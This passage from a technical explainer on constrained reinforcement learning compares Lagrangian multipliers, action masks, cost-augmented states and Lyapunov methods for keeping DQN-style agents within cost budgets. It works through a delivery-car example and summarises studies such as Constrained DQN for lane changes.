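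They prove two results for this procedure, assuming that some policy stays strictly within every limit, that rewards and costs are bounded, and that the measured costs are correct on average. First, the long-run average cost is within the budget with probability 1. Second, the long-run average reward is within ηB²/2 of the best possible, where η is the step size of the dual update and B is the largest difference between the cost of one step and the budget. For the delivery car, B is 2, so a step size of 0.1 guarantees an average reward of at least 7.33 − 0.2 = 7.13. The first result is stronger than the one for a mixture because it applies to each car's sequence of trips, not only to the average over random draws.

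However, the average cost can take a long time to come down to the budget. The method starts λ at zero, so the car begins with seven short trips and exceeds the budget by a total of 14. The later cycles meet the budget exactly, so they never make up for this excess. After T trips the average cost is about 2 + 14/T, which is still 2.01 after 1,400 trips. Starting λ at 1.4 would avoid the seven short trips.

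λ works here as a memory. As long as it stays above zero, it equals its starting value plus the step size times the total excess so far, so it tells the network whether the agent has recently used too much of its budget. A deterministic agent with memory can solve the monitoring problem too. It can visit locations 0, 1, 1, 0, 2, 2 and then start again, which gives each location a third of the time. A network that sees only its current location can't follow this schedule, because it has to leave location 0 in a different direction each time.

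In the monitoring problem, the version with λ as an input switched policies as soon as λ₁ passed 1. An ordinary method that learns while λ changes, which Calvo-Fullana and colleagues also tried, switched roughly 8,000 ten-step runs late because it first had to relearn its policy. They then tested their method on a larger area, where the agent had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions. All 100 test runs of 200,000 steps met all four requirements. This task had no separate reward to maximise, so it didn't test how much reward the method gives up to meet its limits.

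Their experiments used policy gradients, but the method works with any reinforcement-learning algorithm, including a DQN. For the delivery car, the network would take the state and λ as inputs and learn the functions 10 − 4λ and 6 − λ. If the replay buffer stores reward and cost separately, the designer can reuse every transition with many values of λ. Changing λ then no longer makes the estimates outdated, which was the main weakness of a single network for the penalised reward. But the network has to be accurate over a range of λ, and the agent needs a way to measure its cost after deployment, such as a sensor that counts the delivery car's close passes.

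An agent with separate estimates of reward and cost can do part of this without taking λ as an input. Once SafeDSR has been trained, λ affects only which action it chooses, so Girstl and colleagues could adjust only λ after they had moved the marked cells and updated the cost weights. The benefit varied between tests. The successor features still described the agent's old behaviour, whereas a network with λ as an input would also learn how later choices depend on λ.

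### Policies that settle

A policy with adjustable action probabilities can converge to the right mixture of actions if training keeps it from jumping between extremes. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* proposes changing the policy more slowly than λ. In a simulation with one state and two actions, the agent had to take a costly action at least half the time. With step sizes of 1/k for the policy and 1/√k for λ, the probability of taking that action converged to 1/2. With the step sizes reversed, λ converged but the probability kept swinging between its extremes.

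This is the opposite of the usual advice, which is to update λ slowly to reduce overshoot. According to the post, nearly all CMDP learning papers that use two timescales update λ on the slower one. The post's author hadn't seen a complete analysis of the reversed order and was worried by its slow convergence even in such a simple example. It also doesn't suit a greedy Q-network, whose action probabilities can't change gradually.

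Lu and colleagues make the policy change smoothly with λ by adding a bonus for randomness to the reward. The bonus is τ times the entropy of the policy, a measure of how evenly it spreads its choices. For a single decision, the best policy then takes each action with probability proportional to exp(value/τ). The delivery car takes the short route with probability

p = 1/(1 + exp(−(4 − 3λ)/τ))

where 4 − 3λ is the difference between the penalised values of the two routes. With τ = 0.1, p is exactly 1/3 at λ = 1.356. There is now a single value of λ at which the average cost equals the budget, and a network saved at that point has the right policy.

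The dual update settles at λ = 1.356 only if its steps are small enough. Near that value, if each update uses the average cost of many trips, it multiplies the remaining error in λ by 1 − 2η/τ, so the error shrinks only if the step size η is below τ. A larger τ allows larger steps but makes the agent take inferior actions more often. For example, if the budget were 5 and λ were 0, the car should always take the short route, but with τ = 1 it would take the long one on 1.8% of trips. In a longer task, the bonus also makes the agent's choices random in every state, although randomness in one state may be enough.

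The final policy of Lu and colleagues' method is close to optimal, so there is no need to store or mix earlier ones. Their fastest version needs on the order of 1/ε² policy updates, ignoring logarithmic factors, to bring both the lost reward and the violation down to about ε. It solves the problem for each λ almost exactly before changing λ. A simpler version makes one policy update per change in λ and needs about 1/ε³·⁵ updates, so halving ε multiplies the number of updates by about 11, compared with about 4 for the fastest version. Both versions also penalise large values of λ. In a test with one decision and two actions, much like the delivery car example, an ordinary method oscillated, while theirs reduced both the lost reward and the violation to zero.

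These guarantees cover policies stored in tables or built from fixed features, but they don't extend to deep Q-networks. With the simpler version's step size, each policy update sets the action probabilities proportional to exp(Q/τ), where Q includes the future entropy bonuses. A DQN could use the same idea by drawing its actions from these probabilities and replacing the maximum in its target with the smooth version τ log Σ exp(Q(s′,a′)/τ). The designer would have to keep sampling actions this way after training, because always taking the highest-valued action would bring back the original problem.

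### The reward hypothesis

These examples also bear on the reward hypothesis, the idea that a single reward can express any goal. They don't contradict a weak version of it, which requires only that the best constrained policy be optimal for some reward, because a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal. But a useful reward must also rank the right policy above the wrong ones, and no weighted combination of the rewards in the monitoring problem does this.

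Zahavy and colleagues prove more generally that for some goals in their class, no fixed reward on states and actions has exactly the same best policies as the goal. Their title still says that reward is enough, because an algorithm for ordinary rewards can solve these problems if the reward changes during training. Making λ part of the state has a similar effect. The reward r − λc is then a fixed function of the enlarged state, although something outside the agent still has to update λ. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* also concludes that one fixed combination of rewards isn't enough, but that methods for single rewards remain useful as parts of a constrained algorithm.

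Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, work out exactly which goals a single reward can express. They describe a goal as a set of preferences between possible histories, including random mixtures of them. A reward with a suitable discount can represent these preferences if and only if they satisfy five axioms. Four come from expected utility theory, and the fifth concerns how preferences change when an extra step comes first. One of the four is independence, which requires that someone who prefers A to B also prefers a coin toss between A and C to a coin toss between B and C.

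Preferences under an average budget can violate independence. With a budget of 2, the delivery firm prefers always taking the long route to always taking the short one, because only the long route is within budget. If a coin toss before each trip decides whether the car stays at the depot, taking the short route on the remaining trips gives an average reward of 5 and an average cost of 2, which is within budget. The long route gives a reward of 3 and a cost of 0.5, so the firm now prefers the short route. No single reward can produce both preferences, because the coin toss would halve the value of each route and add the same amount to both, leaving their order unchanged.

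A defender of the hypothesis can reply that the budget is a poor description of what the firm cares about. If every close pass does the same harm, it should count equally whether or not other trips are cancelled, as it does under a fixed penalty. This argument is good when people are willing to trade the harm against reward, but weaker when the limit itself is the requirement. If a city caps the average number of close passes per scheduled trip, a firm that cancels half of its trips can send the others through the centre without breaking the rule.

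## Limits on every episode or every step

Suppose the average cost per episode has a budget of 2, and an agent completes nine episodes at a cost of 0 and one at a cost of 20. The average is 2, so the agent meets the budget even though one episode's cost was ten times that amount. The dual update doesn't correct this. Each zero-cost episode lowers λ by 2η and the other episode raises it by 18η, so λ ends the ten episodes at its starting value, provided it never reached zero. Ten episodes at a cost of 2 would also leave λ unchanged.

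If costs can be negative, safe steps can even offset unsafe ones within an episode. In *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Instantaneously Constrained Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Li, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues give the example of a small control system whose variables should never rise above zero. The best unconstrained controller already keeps their sum over time below zero, so a limit on the sum changes nothing, but the controller still breaks the per-step limit at time step 2. They instead count only the excess at each step, max(0, g), and require the total to be zero, so that safe steps can't offset unsafe ones.

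The delivery car can use the same idea if the budget of 2 applies to every trip. The penalised values are then 10 − 2λ and 6, as with the earlier penalty on the excess alone. With a step size of 0.1, each short trip raises λ by 0.2. After at most eleven short trips, λ is above 2 and the car stays on the long route, without the cycle that an average limit produced. However, as with the step limits in Safe-Deep Q-Learning, λ can never fall. If the car keeps choosing a random route on 10% of trips, 5% of its trips are short and raise λ further, and after 10,000 trips λ is about 100. Slater's condition gives no upper bound on λ here, because no policy can have an excess below zero.

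The car also has to break the limit several times before the penalty is large enough to stop it. If the designer already knows which actions are unsafe, an action mask can rule them out from the start.

### Masking inside the target

Kalweit and colleagues build the mask into Q-learning itself. Their algorithm, Constrained DQN, uses the target

y = r + γ max Q(s′,a′; θ⁻), with the maximum over the safe actions in s′ only

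and takes the best safe action when it acts. In their small decision tree, branch A is the safe one worth 2, and branch B leads to the choice between an unsafe path worth 3 and a safe one worth 1. The immediate rewards before the end are zero, and the table ignores discounting.

| Where the mask applies | Learned value of A | Learned value of B | Branch taken | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 2 | 3 | B | 3, by the unsafe path |
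| Action choice only | 2 | 3 | B | 1 |
| Action choice and target | 2 | 1 | A | 2 |

Kalweit and colleagues then added more branches with tempting but unsafe paths. They compared their method, masked Q-learning, with Q-learning that received a reward of minus infinity for entering an unsafe state. The masked version needed 25% fewer samples to find the best policy with one such branch, and up to 90% fewer with ten. The comparison favours the masked agent because it had the list of unsafe states in advance, while the penalised agent had to enter each one to learn that it was unsafe.

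### The lane-change study

In the larger test, a motorway task, Constrained DQN had to satisfy three constraints. The first forbade lane changes that a simple traffic model predicted to be unsafe. The second required the car to keep right when it had a gap of at least ten seconds. The third, for comfort, used a learned prediction of the number of lane changes over the next five decisions and limited it to two.

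All agents trained for 2.5 million gradient steps on the same fixed set of 500,000 transitions, which a randomly exploring policy had collected. Kalweit and colleagues compared Constrained DQN with three alternatives:

- a DQN with the mask at action choice only
- a DQN with fixed penalties in the reward for changing lanes and for driving further left
- a DQN with fixed penalties in the loss, which they call Lagrangian

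For each of the two penalty methods, they tried 50 random settings of the weights, with half as many gradient steps per setting. They kept the setting with the fewest violations among those where the agent still changed lanes. Both methods also used the safety mask when acting, so the comparison with them covers only the keep-right and comfort rules.

Over ten training runs, in traffic of 20 to 80 vehicles, Constrained DQN was the only agent that satisfied all the constraints at every step. It also drove close to the desired speed and varied least between runs. The penalty methods gave inconsistent results, and in the search over weights, every setting led to either fast driving with many violations or slow driving with few. The agent that applied the mask only when choosing actions did worst, staying in its initial lane in every run. One possible reason is that its values were learned as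 if it would change lanes often, so the predicted number of lane changes was too high for the comfort rule, which blocked each one.

The result supports masking in the target over masking at action choice alone. It says little about Lagrangian methods, because the "Lagrangian" agent has no dual update. Its loss for an action that breaks a rule is

[y − Q(s,a)]² + λQ(s,a)²

with a weight λ that stays fixed during training. This loss is lowest at Q = y/(1 + λ), so with λ = 1 an action worth 50 gets an estimate of 25. The penalty discourages violations here because the rewards, and therefore the values, are mostly positive. If an action were worth −50, its estimate would rise to −25 and the violation would look better. An adaptive multiplier on a separate cost might have settled between the fast settings and the slow ones, or it might have swung between the two, but the study didn't try one.

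Kalweit and colleagues also trained Constrained DQN on recordings of human drivers on German motorways, so no car had to explore on a real road. From 147 hours of data, they extracted about 20,000 transitions, including about 5,000 lane changes. In simulations with 20 to 40 vehicles, the resulting agent drove as well as the one trained on simulated data, but the two differed more in denser traffic.

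### What a mask requires

The mask needs a rule that identifies unsafe actions before the agent takes them. In the lane-change study, this rule was a model of how other vehicles move. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2025) describes the same drawback in shields, which block unsafe actions according to rules in formal logic and also depend on prior information about the system. If the designer's model is wrong, the agent can follow the mask and still cause an accident.

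A designer who is unsure may forbid too much. Li and colleagues warn that safe sets computed in advance can be conservative and produce a policy that gets less reward than it could. For the delivery car, a mask that removed every road with cyclists would remove both routes.

At least one action must also stay allowed in every state. Kalweit and colleagues treat keeping the lane as always safe and give safety priority when rules conflict. In other tasks, an action that is harmless now may lead to a state where every action is unsafe, such as being in a narrow street with cyclists at both ends. The designer then has to forbid entering the street, which requires predicting more than one step ahead.

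The comfort rule is weaker than a rule about a single action because it limits the expected number of lane changes, which a network has to estimate. The car can still change lanes more than twice if the estimate is too low or if the actual number varies around its average.

### Multipliers that vary by state

When a designer can't write the mask in advance, the agent can instead learn a separate penalty weight for each state. *Value constrained model-free continuous control* does this with a network that outputs λ(s) along with the reward and cost estimates. Nearby states get similar weights, so the network can also output a weight for a state that didn't appear in training. In a DQN with a cost limit, the agent would take the action with the highest Q_r(s,a) − λ(s)Q_c(s,a), and λ(s) would rise in states where the expected future cost was too high.

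The paper tested a separate multiplier for each state on a simulated four-legged robot, the Minitaur, which had to walk at 0.5 metres per second or faster while using as little power as possible. With a single multiplier, the robot swung between walking too slowly on little power and too fast on a lot of power before it eventually converged. With a multiplier for each state, it stayed closer to the target speed and used slightly less power, and the multipliers were lower on average.

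The paper also compared its adaptive method with fixed weights on the power penalty, using a reward that stopped increasing above the target speed. The robot stood still at the largest weight. At the three smaller weights, it exceeded the target speed by 0.13 to 0.26 metres per second, with an average penalty of 251 to 808 watts. With the adaptive method, it exceeded the target by 0.05 metres per second, with an average penalty of 143 watts.

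These limits apply in every state, but each one limits the expected total from that state onwards, not every step. With γ = 0.99, a minimum speed of 0.5 becomes a minimum value of 0.5/(1 − 0.99) = 50. A robot that stands still for one step and then walks at 0.51 forever has a value of 0.99 × 51 = 50.49, so it meets the limit. Some states may have no action that meets a fixed limit; the paper's example is a pendulum that still has to swing up. There, λ(s) would keep rising unless the designer capped it.

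Two problems of a single multiplier remain with λ(s). Its update relies on estimated values, so an underestimated cost can keep the weight too low, and a greedy DQN still can't randomise. The delivery car decides in only one state, so a multiplier for that state is the same as a single multiplier, and under an average budget the car would go through the same cycle of three trips.

### The cost spent so far

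When a limit applies to a whole episode, the agent needs a record of earlier costs, as the delivery car did when it passed the junction twice with a total budget of 5. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (Jiang, Mai and colleagues, 2023) therefore adds the total cost so far to the state. The agent receives the ordinary reward as long as this total is within the budget. If the total exceeds the budget, the agent loses λ times the whole cost of the episode. The penalty at the step that crosses the limit covers all costs up to and including that step, and the penalty at each later step covers that step's own cost.

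The car's values at the second visit are then as follows.

| Spent at the first visit | Short route | Long route | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 − 8λ | 6 | Long, if λ is above 1/2 |
| 1 | 10 | 6 | Short |

With any λ above 1/2, the car takes each route once, in either order. Every trip earns 16 and costs exactly 5, whereas the randomised policy without memory met the budget only on average. A greedy network that receives the cost so far as an input can represent the better policy and doesn't need an exact value of λ.

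Jiang and colleagues prove that an infinite λ gives the best policy among those that never exceed the budget. For a finite λ, they bound the probability of exceeding it. Let R be the highest expected reward without any limit and R₀ the highest when every episode must stay within the budget. The best penalised policy scores at least R₀, and its reward before the penalty is at most R. The expected penalty is therefore at most R − R₀. Each violating episode has a penalty of more than λd, so

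P(violation) ≤ (R − R₀)/(λd)

For the car, R is 20, R₀ is 16 and d is 5. The formula gives λ = 80 to guarantee a violation probability of at most 1%, although any λ above 1/2 already reduces that probability to zero.

A second theorem gives a λ large enough to meet the average budget. Its formula divides by the difference between the budget and the highest average cost that episodes within the budget can contribute. The car can incur a cost of exactly 5, the whole budget, on every trip, so the formula would divide by zero. A large λ also imposes a stricter limit than the average budget does. With one visit and a budget of 2, any λ above 1 makes the car take the long route every time, for a reward of 6 instead of 7.33.

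The DQN that Jiang and colleagues build on this idea can lower λ but can't raise it again if it falls too far. It starts λ at a preset value and multiplies it by 0.95 whenever all recent episodes have stayed under the budget, until λ reaches a preset minimum. They acknowledge that both preset values may need tuning for each environment. The penalties also contain a factor of 1/γᵗ, which cancels the discounting so that late costs count in full. After 200 steps at γ = 0.99, this factor is about 7.5. The penalty therefore depends on the time step, which the network's input doesn't include.

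They tested the agent on an eight-by-eight grid where the shortest path to the goal crosses pits. Entering a pit cost between 1 and 1.5, and the average budget was 2. After about 1,000 episodes, their DQN met the budget. A plain DQN earned more reward but exceeded it. The results are averages over five runs and don't include the share of episodes that went over the budget, so they don't show how well the agent limits cost in each episode. The test also didn't include a Lagrangian DQN. In a separate test that extended the idea to SAC, fixed weights of 1, 5 and 10 all worked well, while a weight of 0.001 had almost no effect. That fits the car example, where a wide range of weights gives the same policy.

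### A fixed reward instead of a changing multiplier

The running total can also replace the multiplier under a long-run average limit. Yu, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, add to the state a number z that records the total excess so far. Each short trip by the delivery car raises z by 2 and each long trip lowers it by 1. The agent trains on

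r + Φ(z) − Φ(z′)

where z′ is the total after the step. The function Φ is zero when z is negative, grows with z² at first and then becomes a straight line. Raising z therefore brings a penalty and lowering it brings a bonus, both of which are larger when z is high. A 2022 method by Sootla and colleagues instead gives a reward of minus infinity once an agent has exhausted its budget. That targets a limit on every episode, whereas the straight line keeps the penalty for each step bounded.

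When the rewards for a whole run are added up, the intermediate values of Φ cancel, leaving the total reward minus Φ at the final z. Suppose Φ is 0.1z² up to z = 20 and has a constant slope of 4 after that. Over 1,000 trips, the car does best with 336 short trips, which put it 8 over its total budget of 2,000, or 0.008 per trip. The slope of Φ acts as λ here, and it reaches the crossing point of 4/3 at z = 6.67.

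This would help a DQN in much the same way as giving the network λ as an input. The reward function never changes, so the dual update no longer makes the estimates outdated.

Yu and colleagues don't use a neural network, though. They prove that over T steps, both the lost reward and the total violation grow in proportion to √T, apart from logarithmic factors, so the violation per step shrinks towards zero. The proof assumes finitely many states and actions, known rewards and costs, and a known amount of slack in the budget. Their algorithm divides the range of z from −2T to 2T into intervals of 1/√T, which for 10,000 steps gives about four million values of z for each original state. A network could take z as a single extra input, but the guarantee would no longer apply.

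### Lyapunov functions

The methods so far either require unsafe actions to be identified in advance or learn from violations. *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chow, Nachum and colleagues, 2018) starts from a policy that already meets the budget and allows only changes that keep it within the budget. In control theory, a Lyapunov function is a measure of a system's state that doesn't increase as the system runs, such as the energy of a pendulum with friction. The paper uses a Lyapunov function, L(s), to limit the cost an agent may still incur from state s.

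Suppose the delivery car starts with the policy of taking the long route on both visits to the junction. Its expected cost is 2, which leaves 3 of the budget of 5. The method divides this spare amount equally between the two decisions. The allowance is then 5 at the first visit, 2.5 at the second and 0 at the end of the trip. A new policy must satisfy, in every state,

expected cost now + expected L(s′) ≤ L(s)

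At each visit, the expected cost can be at most 2.5, so the car may take the short route with probability 1/2. Its average reward rises from 12 to 16, and its average cost is 5. Adding the conditions for the two visits cancels the intermediate allowance and leaves a total expected cost of at most 5, so the budget holds. The same argument works for longer episodes.

The DQN version has three value networks, for reward, cost and the number of steps remaining. In each state, it chooses action probabilities by solving a small linear programme, and another network learns to reproduce these probabilities. It can therefore represent a randomised policy, unlike a greedy DQN. But the limit applies only to the average cost, and a quarter of the car's trips still have a cost of 8.

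Chow and colleagues prove, for a known environment, that every policy in the sequence is feasible if the first one is. The sequence is guaranteed to reach the best reward only if it starts sufficiently close to the best policy. A designer can start with the lowest-cost policy, but if that policy is unknown, finding it may require unsafe exploration. With neural networks, errors in the cost estimate can also make an unsafe policy pass the test. Kushwaha and Biron still list the validity of Lyapunov functions under such approximation as an open problem.

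Chow and colleagues compared the Lyapunov DQN with a plain DQN and with a Lagrangian DQN whose multiplier they had chosen by an extensive search. The agent had to cross a grid of 625 cells, 30% of which were obstacles. It could pass through obstacles, but each one counted as 1 toward a limit of 1 or 5. The network's input was either the agent's position or an image of the grid. The Lyapunov DQN earned good rewards, in some cases close to those of the plain DQN. The Lagrangian DQN often earned less, violated the limit more during training and depended heavily on its starting conditions.

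The Lagrangian multiplier in the main comparison was thus a fixed weight. In an appendix, a multiplier learned by gradient steps did about as badly or worse, but that test predates the use of PID control and most other remedies for overshoot. All the agents started from a random policy, so the proof didn't cover the beginning of training. Chow and colleagues observed only that once their algorithm had found a safe policy, its later policies stayed safe.

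Later results were less favourable to the Lyapunov method. In the pit grid of Jiang and colleagues, a 2019 version earned the most reward among the constrained agents, but its average cost was more than twice the budget. Jiang and colleagues blame such failures on errors in estimated costs, which their own method avoids by recording the cost already incurred.

### Multipliers as a guide to learning

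A Lagrange multiplier can also help when a mask already enforces the limit. *Weakly Coupled Deep Q-Networks* (El Shar and Jiang, 2023) studies tasks whose separate parts share a resource at each step, such as electric cars that share a limited number of charging stations. The agent observes the shared limit in each state, so it can always choose a permitted combination of actions. But the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of parts.

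The method drops the shared limit and subtracts λ from the reward for each unit of the resource used. Each part then becomes a small, separate problem that a subagent can learn quickly. Adding λ times the available amount back to the parts' combined optimal value gives an upper bound on the best value achievable within the limit, for the same reason that the dual function is an upper bound on the best feasible reward.

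Suppose two delivery cars reach the junction together and only one may take the short route. The best permitted reward is 10 + 6 = 16. With a charge of λ for the short route, each car earns the larger of 10 − λ and 6, and the upper bound is

λ + 2 max(10 − λ, 6)

The bound is 20 at λ = 0, 18 at λ = 2, 16 at λ = 4 and 18 at λ = 6. The lowest of these, 16, is exact here. If the main agent's network estimated the value of the cars' position as 19, the bound would show that the estimate was at least 3 too high.

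El Shar and Jiang compute the bounds for a preset list of multipliers, without a dual update. The tabular version of their algorithm lowers any estimate above the smallest bound to that bound. In their example, three parts with three states and two actions each give 216 combinations of state and action. After trying six well-chosen combinations, the agent has seen every state-action pair in each part, so it can estimate a bound for all 216. Early bounds can be wrong because the subagents are still learning, but the tabular version converges to the correct values.

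They tested the deep version on vehicle charging, inventory control and matching advertisements to users. It learned faster than DQN and related methods on tasks with up to ten parts and 310 actions. They point out that these tasks differ from CMDPs, where the budget covers the total cost over all steps. Their results therefore don't show that a multiplier can keep a DQN within such a budget.

### Protection during training

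The methods differ most in what happens before training has finished.

| Method | What it limits | Protection during training |
|---|---|---|
| Mask in the target and at action choice | Each step | From the first step, if the mask is correct and covers random actions |
| Multiplier for each state | Expected future cost from each state | None until the multipliers and values have adjusted |
| Spent cost in the state, with a penalty | Every episode, if the penalty is large enough | None, because the agent learns from violations |
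| Running excess z in the state | Long-run average | Bounded total violation in the tabular version, but single steps can exceed the limit |
| Lyapunov-based DQN | Average cost | From a feasible starting policy, while the estimates are accurate |
| Weakly coupled DQN | Combined actions at each step | From the first step, because the agent chooses only permitted combinations |

Exploration can break a limit even when the values are correct. Suppose the delivery car has accumulated a cost of 4 against a limit of 5 and reaches the junction for the second time. If it picks a random route with probability ε = 0.1, it takes the short route on 5% of such visits and ends the trip with a total cost of 8. Lowering ε to zero after training prevents these violations from then on, but they still occur during training.

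If the designer knows the cost of each action, a mask can use the recorded spending to prevent them during training too. It must look further ahead than the next action, however. With a budget of 4.5, taking the short route first leaves 0.5, which isn't enough for either route at the second visit. The mask therefore has to remove an action whenever

cost so far + cost of the action + lowest possible future cost > budget

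For the first visit, the short route gives 4 + 1 = 5, so the mask removes it. The long route gives 1 + 1 = 2 and stays available. When costs are random, the last two terms must be worst-case costs, because averages would let some episodes exceed the budget.

Jiang and colleagues use a learned version of this rule in their SAC agent. Before choosing an action, the agent adds the recorded cost to an estimate of future cost. It learns this estimate from experience, so early in training it can still choose actions that take it over the budget.
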